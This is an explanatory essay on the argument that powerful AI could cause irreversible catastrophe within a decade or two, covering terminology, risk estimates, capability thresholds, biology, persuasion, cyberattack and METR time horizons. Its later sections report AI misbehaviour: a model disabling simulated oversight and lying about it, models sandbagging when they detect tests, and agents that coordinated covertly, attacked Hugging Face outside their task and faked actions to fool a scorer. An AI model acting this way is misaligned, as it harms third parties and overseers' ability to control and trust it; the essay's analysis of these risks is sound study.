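# Near in time, lasting in effect: the argument that powerful AI could bring severe risks within a decade or two

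## What does it mean to call an AI risk near in time but lasting in effect?

Many researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) think that if AI ever causes a catastrophe, it could come within the next ten or twenty years. They add that some possible outcomes, most clearly human extinction, would be irreversible. The claim is therefore about both how soon the harmful event happens and how long its effects last. Here, a *near-term risk* is a risk that the event happens within about twenty years, however long its effects last. A *lasting effect* is one that persists for generations or that nobody can reverse.

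Older writing about AI uses "near-term" for something else, and the difference causes a good deal of confusion about the argument.

### Two camps and their vocabulary

In the late 2010s, AI experts who wrote about the technology's future fell into two groups, which Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, called "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists focus on near-term AI, which Baum defines as AI that already exists or that developers could build within a few years. Futurists focus on long-term AI, especially systems that could equal or exceed human thought. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, divided the concerns by topic, separating immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias (a program's systematic unfairness to some group of people) from the less certain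 prospect of AI with broad superhuman abilities, or superintelligence.

Baum, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh all wanted the near-term and long-term camps to cooperate. Baum proposed joint work on social norms, design techniques and policies that would improve any AI, whether built soon or much later. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that policies and collaborations formed now could shape long-run outcomes, and that people working on present problems could use the long-term camp's forecasts.

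Baum, however, defines near-term AI by date and long-term AI mostly by ability. This inconsistency mattered little while most people assumed that very capable AI was far off. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described how that assumption gave way. Expecting human-level AI before 2050 was once a bold claim. Toner recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By 2025, the forecasts of industry leaders and traditional sceptics ranged from about three years to about twenty. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses Ege Erdil's forecast as its example of a *long* one. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. These forecasts place the "long-term" problem within about twenty years, although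 the problem itself has not changed.

In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to the outsized attention that artificial general intelligence (AGI) receives while models already in use need governing. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but experts use the term in such different ways that Toner avoids it. Anyone who gives a date for AGI therefore has to define it. By September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive had declared that AGI "has arrived", according to a headline in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

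### Taking the distinction apart

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) made the most useful correction to the distinction between near-term and long-term AI issues in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They noticed that the same author often defined the two terms by different standards. For example, in a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage described near-term issues as those that society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. He was defining near-term issues by when people feel the effects and long-term issues by how capable AI is.

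Prunkl and Whittlestone found four dimensions inside the two words:

- *Capabilities*: does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts*: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future?
- *Certainty*: does it concern well-understood problems or speculative ones?
- *Extremity*: does it concern harms of every size, or mainly the very large ones?

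Each of these is a matter of degree. The authors treat certainty and extremity as reasons why researchers choose one topic over another. Only capabilities and impacts concern time, and the authors use them as the axes of a chart. The table below places four examples on the same axes.

| | Effects that pass | Effects that last |
|---|---|---|
| AI of roughly today's kind | A company releases a chatbot too early, and it insults its users | Automated decisions about welfare or credit deepen inequality for good |
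| Much more advanced AI | A system escapes its operators' control, and authorities contain it at great cost | People permanently lose control of AI systems |

Prunkl and Whittlestone most wanted colleagues to notice that current AI could have long-term effects. They suggested that unfairness in the algorithms of 2020 could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and that products that rely on large amounts of data could permanently change how much privacy people expect. Researchers who equated "current AI" with "immediate effects" would never study either question. A risk can therefore be near on the capabilities axis and long on the impacts axis, even without superintelligence.

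The argument about near-term catastrophe belongs mostly in the lower right corner of the chart, but the chart needs a separate measure of calendar time. Its capabilities axis shows how advanced a system is. In 2020 that axis could also serve as a rough calendar, with "much more advanced" taken to mean "decades away", but it no longer can. Baum had already separated capability from calendar time in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), which lists six ways to define the near, medium and long term: calendar years, feasibility, certainty, capability, size of impact and urgency. When calendar years are treated separately, "near in time but lasting in effect" no longer sounds paradoxical. A very advanced system might arrive in 2032, cause damage within a year, and leave effects that people still live with in 2150 or, in the worst case, leave no people alive by then.

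Prunkl and Whittlestone retell a 2016 exchange that shows what goes wrong when writers blur this distinction. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being imminent. They were right about Bostrom, but the argument in its present form does depend on the date, so a good survey of when experts expect such AI would now be relevant evidence.

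### Catastrophic, existential, permanent

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a vast scale, from which recovery may still be possible. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The essay *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* points out that extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. A regime or a set of values that nobody could ever dislodge might be another.

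Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, made a similar distinction for loss of control over AI. They rate an event by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gives three grades. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great suffering but people can contain it, though perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

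The grades are more useful than the graph that goes with them. Stix and colleagues plotted twelve scenarios from the literature, but they used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so the plot can't show much about whether the two differ in practice. Their strict grade is also narrower than existential risk. It covers extinction but leaves out disempowerment, in which humans survive without any say over their future, because they considered that outcome too uncertain. Still, a disaster can in principle be both enormous and containable. Official definitions differ on whether a loss of control can be reversed. As Stix and colleagues read them, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows that people might regain control after losing it, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a loss with no clear way back.

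*Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. People often assume that concern about extinction depends on this view, but Alexander (2022) argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that a danger that could soon kill everyone now alive is reason for concern without it. The dispute has a long literature, and the argument below does not settle it.

### The argument in four premises

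Different authors phrase the case differently, but most versions reduce to this:

1. Arrival: AI systems with dangerous capabilities may exist within a decade or two. (A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could enable large-scale harm, through misuse or through the system's own actions.)
2. Severity: such systems could cause a catastrophe.
3. Persistence: nobody could undo some of the outcomes.
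4. Preparation: the safeguards take years to build.

Therefore the risk deserves serious effort now.

The premises about arrival, severity and persistence all contain a "may" or a "could", so the argument doesn't predict that disaster will happen. Persistence raises the stakes, and it also rules out the main way societies have made dangerous technologies safer, which is to have accidents and learn from them. That method doesn't work when nobody can undo the outcome. The premise about preparation explains why the conclusion applies now. If engineers and legislators could put good safeguards in place within a few weeks, it would be sensible to wait and see what kind of AI turned up.

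Brauner and Chan (2023) gave an early popular version of this argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME magazine. In May of that year, more than a hundred AI professors, along with other scholars and industry executives, had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan had helped write it and collect the signatures. They explained that many signers feared people might build powerful AI they could not control "within this decade or the next ones". They cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who then expected AI to surpass human cognitive abilities broadly within five to twenty years. "Twenty years is short," they wrote, compared with climate policy and given the complexity of the global institutions needed.

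Much of their article answers a complaint from the presentist side, that talk of extinction distracts from harm already happening. Brauner and Chan replied that both have common causes. They described a health system's algorithm that was supposed to allocate care by need but used past spending as its measure of need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. The designers got what they had specified and not what they wanted. The same failure in a far more powerful system is the thing the signers feared. (The shared cause makes cooperation sensible. It does not show that the larger danger is real.)

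*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), is the academic statement of the argument. The journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Its 25 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They present all four premises. They wrote that "we must take seriously the possibility" of AI that outperforms people across many critical domains "within the current decade or the next". They described systems that pursue undesirable goals by winning trust, acquiring money, copying themselves across servers and exploiting flaws in the software behind banks and militaries, and warned that people might irreversibly lose control of such systems. They also noted that societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that for AI "decades could be too long".

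Bengio and colleagues also asserted that being unprepared costs far more than preparing too early. The conclusion leans heavily on that asymmetry, and they did not calculate it. One can at least write down what it would take. Early work is worth its price if

$$p \times q \times r \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that dangerous systems arrive within the period, $q$ the chance that they then cause a catastrophe if nobody prepares, $L$ the size of the loss, $r$ the share of the risk that work begun now removes *beyond* what the same work begun later would remove, and $c$ the cost of starting now. Arrival supplies $p$, and severity supplies $q$ and part of $L$. Persistence makes $L$ larger, because the loss goes on. Preparation is a claim about $r$.

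The weakest point in the four premises is $r$. Safeguards take years to build, but that is a reason to start early only if people know roughly what to build. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, made the classic objection in 2015. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote his comparison of worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we've never set foot on the planet". Someone who makes this objection can accept that the danger is real and still deny that anyone can work on it productively yet.

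As a partial answer, Bengio and colleagues proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches stated capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Such policies are useful even to a legislature that has no idea when AI will reach those milestones. Ng's comparison is also weaker now, because researchers study misbehaviour in working systems and no longer have to imagine all of it. The comparison still applies somewhat to AI that differs greatly from anything in use.

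Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the most recent version of the case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, and they include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They consider the possibility that AI takes over AI research and development and so compresses years of progress into months or less. The 2023 authors spoke of decades, but Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to do most of this research "within a few years, and possibly all of it".

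The sooner powerful AI arrives, the more the preparation premise matters, and Chan and colleagues defend that premise with an example. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Better AI does little to shorten those last steps. They argue that laws and institutions also take years to establish, so a government that waits until the capabilities exist will act too late.

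Some proponents of this argument acknowledge that it could be wrong. AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulation might hold back even a generally superhuman system. AI might also speed up safety research.

These three documents share authors, so they shouldn't be counted as three independent judgements. Alan Chan co-wrote the TIME article and led the 2026 paper, Jan Brauner co-wrote the TIME article and the *Science* paper, and seven people, including Bengio and Hinton, signed both the *Science* paper and the 2026 one. Over three years, a fairly stable group of researchers kept the structure of their argument and moved the date closer.

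Another way to act on the argument is to delay the dangerous systems rather than build safeguards faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote a July 2026 plan for slowing the race, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare". The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### Likely, possible soon, or worth preparing for

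Public debate tends to conflate the claims that catastrophe is likely, that it is possible soon, and that it is worth preparing for. One researcher's recent statements show how much these claims can differ.

Paul Christiano, a long-established AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* describes a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which covers the severity, permanence and timing of the harm. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% annual risk would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that the risk rises to roughly 6% in each of the last two. He presented these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

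On those figures, catastrophe within three years is unlikely, but Christiano still judged that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thought catastrophe was possible soon and worth preparing for, even though it probably wouldn't happen.

By November he was making a stronger claim. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that in Toronto he spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and of "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That comes close to claiming that catastrophe is likely, but it is conditional, and he hoped governments would slow development down. The condition does not explain the whole change, because his one-year estimate also rose. On a podcast published on 16 November he called the risk of takeover over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin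 (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That was more than double the figure he had given for roughly the same event about ten weeks earlier. Among his reasons were the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Estimates that change this quickly are poor evidence of the true probability, though they are some evidence of what an informed person fears.

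Other figures from the same autumn are not comparable because they are for extinction, a narrower event than takeover, which some or all people might survive. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills *all humans* within the next decade above 10%. He added, Fox Business reported, that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about the superintelligence that might follow them. Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The popular term "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, does not distinguish between such outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use it to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and that no scientific method exists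 for working out the odds of extinction.

None of this defeats the argument, because it doesn't depend on catastrophe being likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the standard point from risk analysis that likelihood and severity are separate, so an improbable event can be just as worrying as a probable one if its consequences are bad enough. People insure their houses against fire for this reason. But a defender of the argument still has to show that the probability is more than negligible and that the preparation would work, because many terrible things are possible within twenty years and nobody can prepare seriously for all of them.

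How far above negligible the risk must be depends on how much the proposed "serious effort" demands. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider making companies report how far they have automated their research, a light enough burden that even a small risk would justify it. Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, and the plan that Kokotajlo helped to write calls for a deal among all the major world powers. A reader could consistently accept all four premises and support the reporting rules, but want much better evidence about arrival and severity before agreeing to a halt.

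## Which dangerous capabilities have AI systems already shown?

The arrival premise concerns the next decade or two, but AI systems already have several dangerous capabilities, at least in part. They can give advice relevant to biological weapons, change people's minds and break into computers. On one well-documented occasion, they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. In each case there is still a gap between what researchers have observed and mass harm, and the gap is large in biology and much smaller in hacking.

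Two official surveys cover most of the evidence up to the end of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published research, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of government research on more than 30 leading systems. Both predate the results of 2026, which have made them out of date on one important point.

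### Help with biological weapons

The AI Security Institute found that models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. In one study that Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. These written tests measure what a model knows, but the worry is about what a person could do with its help. Researchers test this with "uplift" trials, in which they give some people AI and others only the internet, then compare the results.

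In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial entirely on computers. Novices worked through eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with a language model were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

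*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public trial of its kind, tested novices in a real laboratory, with very different results. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI group had no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, finishing all the core tasks involved in making a virus, but it did better on 16 of 17 steps.

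Both of those results are weak evidence on whether AI gave novices a modest benefit. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* reports that only 5.2% of the AI group, about four people, finished the core tasks, which is too few for the trial to have detected such a benefit. The results on the 16 steps are weak evidence because the same people did all of them, so a group that happened to be slightly more able would have led on most. The trial does show that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show whether they helped somewhat, and those models are now well over a year old.

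Researchers also disagree about whom to test. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first, since experts already have the practical skill. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* questions how much of a barrier that skill is, citing among other examples a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed difficult chemistry while building a bomb. One bomber's success is weak evidence about growing viruses, and the laboratory trial is better evidence that hands-on work remains hard for beginners.

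AI systems can already give expert-level advice in biology, but an AI-assisted pandemic is still a forecast. The remaining obstacles are mostly physical. An attacker still has to get equipment and regulated materials and then carry out long procedures correctly. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much AI helps with these steps. Weapons treaties and national laws restrict experiments that would test this on actual biological weapons, so researchers use harmless procedures instead.

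### What a capability threshold does

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone resolves that uncertainty, and many use capability thresholds to make the decision. A company writes down in advance a level of ability it would consider dangerous, tests each new model against it, and commits to particular safeguards if the model reaches that level.

Anthropic's version sets a series of AI Safety Levels, based partly on a model's knowledge and abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model the company released at Level 3. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that Anthropic had not found definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find it. Anthropic therefore treated the threshold as reached and released the model with heightened safeguards.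 Such safeguards include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, meant to block help with weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added precautions to new models that year.

In this case, crossing the threshold meant that the company could no longer show through its tests that the model was safe. That is a much weaker finding than that the model could help someone build a weapon. Requiring proof of safety is sensible when a mistake could kill so many people, but it makes crossing the threshold poor evidence that the model has the dangerous ability.

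Companies' safety frameworks resemble the milestone-triggered policies that Bengio and Hinton's 2023 paper proposed, except that the companies set the milestones and judge whether their own models have reached them. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most of the commitments are voluntary. Leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a model that does so may deliberately underperform, so that the test misses a capability the threshold was supposed to catch. The frameworks also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers can't recall these models, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models.

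### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use

Nobody has properly measured how AI systems' performance on biology tests compares with what they can do in the real world, but two research teams have now measured persuasion in both settings.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

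AI beat a human side that included 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. It won even though the debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
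| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters came back for another eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its output. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

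AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, while AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. Among the people the researchers could contact again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

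In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a scenario closer to what people fear, in which a company secretly tells its chatbot to push a political view. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

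Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by about 21 points.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity can't fully explain it, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, and their opinions moved no further. A passing remark in a conversation about something else probably isn't very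 persuasive. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to go on using it.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since Velez and colleagues also found that an open conversation is very persuasive. But they found that people seldom have such conversations unless they are paid to. To do harm on a mass scale, a persuader would need to get millions of people to sit through long political discussions, and to do so again when the effect faded. Velez and colleagues may understate what a determined company could achieve, because they deliberately gave their chatbot a restrained instruction and did not train it to persuade. However, they also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, which could have the opposite effect.

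An AI system could also cause serious harm by persuading only a few people. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a system with aims of its own could sway the people whose job is to audit it. This would take a handful of successful conversations with people who already talk to the system as part of their work, but neither team tested anything like it.

### Cyberattack

Test results should carry over to real use better for hacking than for tasks that require a laboratory or a patient audience. The skills an AI system shows on a cybersecurity test are much the same ones it would use against a real target.

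AI systems' cyber capabilities have risen quickly. Their success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks went from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. In 2025 models also began to complete tasks that typically require ten years of experience. The AI Security Institute has since reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months. In a competition organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that were already there.

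Criminals and state-linked groups already use these abilities. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, leaving people to make the critical decisions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in February 2026 that they knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. They explained that AI agents (systems that can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions) lose track of long operations and fail to recover from simple errors. The first known attack carried out entirely by an AI system came in July 2026.

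To cause mass harm, an attacker would have to disable systems that people need to live, such as power or water, for a long time. Nothing in either survey comes close to this. AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, and defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, but the answer probably depends on who gets access to the best models.

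### Acting without human direction

Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue that to escape human control altogether, AI systems would need the ability to do so, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that let them.

Until 2026, much of the evidence about that tendency came from staged experiments. In one, researchers told a model to pursue a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. It's fair to object that the researchers had practically told the model to behave this way. That objection is weaker for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

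The best outside account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, using login details that someone had left exposed online and a weakness in how the site handled uploaded data. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI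 model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to the investigation.

The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the code that proves a task complete, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a code they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

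The agents were also surprisingly well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained faked actions, all of them small tests apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, yet over 90% of those already established on the message board joined in. Ajeya Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving, according to Defense One (2026).

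The incident shows that AI agents can carry out an attack lasting several days on a real company without a human choosing the target, something the survey had left open. Such an attack doesn't require malice, since an ordinary test with some broken questions set this one off.

The attack does not show that the agents wanted power or meant to hurt anyone. They did not find a general way to cheat during the period under investigation. The attack faded after many of their runs ended on 12 July and Hugging Face cut off access the next day, whereas agents that nobody could stop would have kept going. The setting may also have mattered, because OpenAI had assigned these agents to break into software. An agent doing someone's accounts might be less likely to try it.

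Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. They had six days on the premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly because there was far too much material to read and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents were often unreliable, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the main facts are not in much doubt.

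### Does dangerous AI have to be general?

All of this happened without AGI, at least on the stricter definitions. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that AI ability is uneven, so a system can be superhuman in one field and mediocre in the rest. A malicious biologist needs a model that is very good at biology, not one that can also run a company. If progress stays uneven, the first harms to whole societies should come from systems like that, well before anything resembling general intelligence.

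How well the argument works depends on what "narrow" means. If it means specialised tools, the best evidence is in biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe a model that designed a heavily modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. But designs from such tools often fail, and someone has to test them in a laboratory. The tools are becoming easier for non-experts to use largely because general-purpose models can now operate them, so some of the danger comes from general-purpose AI.

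The argument is much stronger if "narrow" only means "short of AGI", and cyberattack is the clearest case. AI agents broke into Hugging Face even though they could not reliably do everything a skilled person does.

Transformer concedes that one danger, loss of control, does rely on AGI. That seems slightly too strong after the July incident, in which agents short of AGI ignored the limits of their task for days and the company running them did not stop them in time. But losing control permanently does seem to require broad competence, because a system would have to hide from its overseers, carry out long plans and defeat attempts to shut it down.

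The arrival premise therefore covers capabilities that arrive at different times. AI that helps people hack already exists. AI that gives a trained biologist serious help towards a weapon may exist too, but nobody can yet show whether it does. Only AI that could take control permanently would require something like AGI.

If the argument relies on the earlier dates, its premises about severity and persistence become weaker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" only for risks that affect around a tenth of the world's population. Misuse of narrow AI could plausibly cause harm even on that scale. An existential catastrophe would be much harder to cause, because an engineered disease or an attack on infrastructure would have to leave the survivors unable to rebuild. Someone who thinks AGI is half a century away can set aside much of the case for near-term extinction,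 but still has to take seriously the risk that AI helps a few people start a pandemic or a crippling cyberattack.

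## How soon could more dangerous systems arrive if measured trends continue?

An AI system that could take control permanently would have to follow long plans without losing track of them, and AI agents were still bad at that in early 2026. One way to judge how close such systems are is to measure how long a task AI can complete and how fast that length is growing. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, publishes the best-known measurements. If their trend continues, AI will be able to complete about half of month-long software tasks by 2027 or 2028, and about half of year-long ones between 2028 and 2030.

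Those dates come from extrapolation, which means continuing a measured trend beyond the data. Most of the uncertainty comes from the measurements and from choosing which part of the trend to continue.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, and explains how METR calculates them.

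METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and are asked to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then combines the successful attempts using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. (Times of one hour and four hours combine to two hours, rather than two and a half.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that most tasks have about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's figure.

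Next, METR runs the AI six times on each of the same tasks, and a program scores the results. Human reviewers check suspicious runs in case the AI got a good score without doing the work.

METR then fits a curve. For a given AI, let $p(t)$ be the chance that it completes a task that takes a person time $t$. METR's original method assumes that

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

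The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number $\alpha$ reflects how able the AI is, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. METR chooses the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best match the runs. The result is a logistic curve, which is close to 100% for very short tasks and slopes down towards zero for very long ones. At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, and at 80% it is $\ln 4$, so the two horizons are

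$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \qquad\qquad t_{80} = 2^{(\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta}$$

For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported these figures the same month. The two points determine the whole curve, with $\beta$ at about 0.56. The curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

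Extending the curve to 99% reliability would give GPT-5 a horizon of about 30 seconds, but the curve can't be trusted that far out. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, though people often take them to mean how long an AI can work unattended. The AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, mainly because it often writes a program in one pass where a person would revise it repeatedly.

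The AI's chance of success on a particular 16-hour task may also be far better or worse than even. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its own horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. The result varied from run to run only on the rest. An AI's horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks it can do at all, and running it again often doesn't help.

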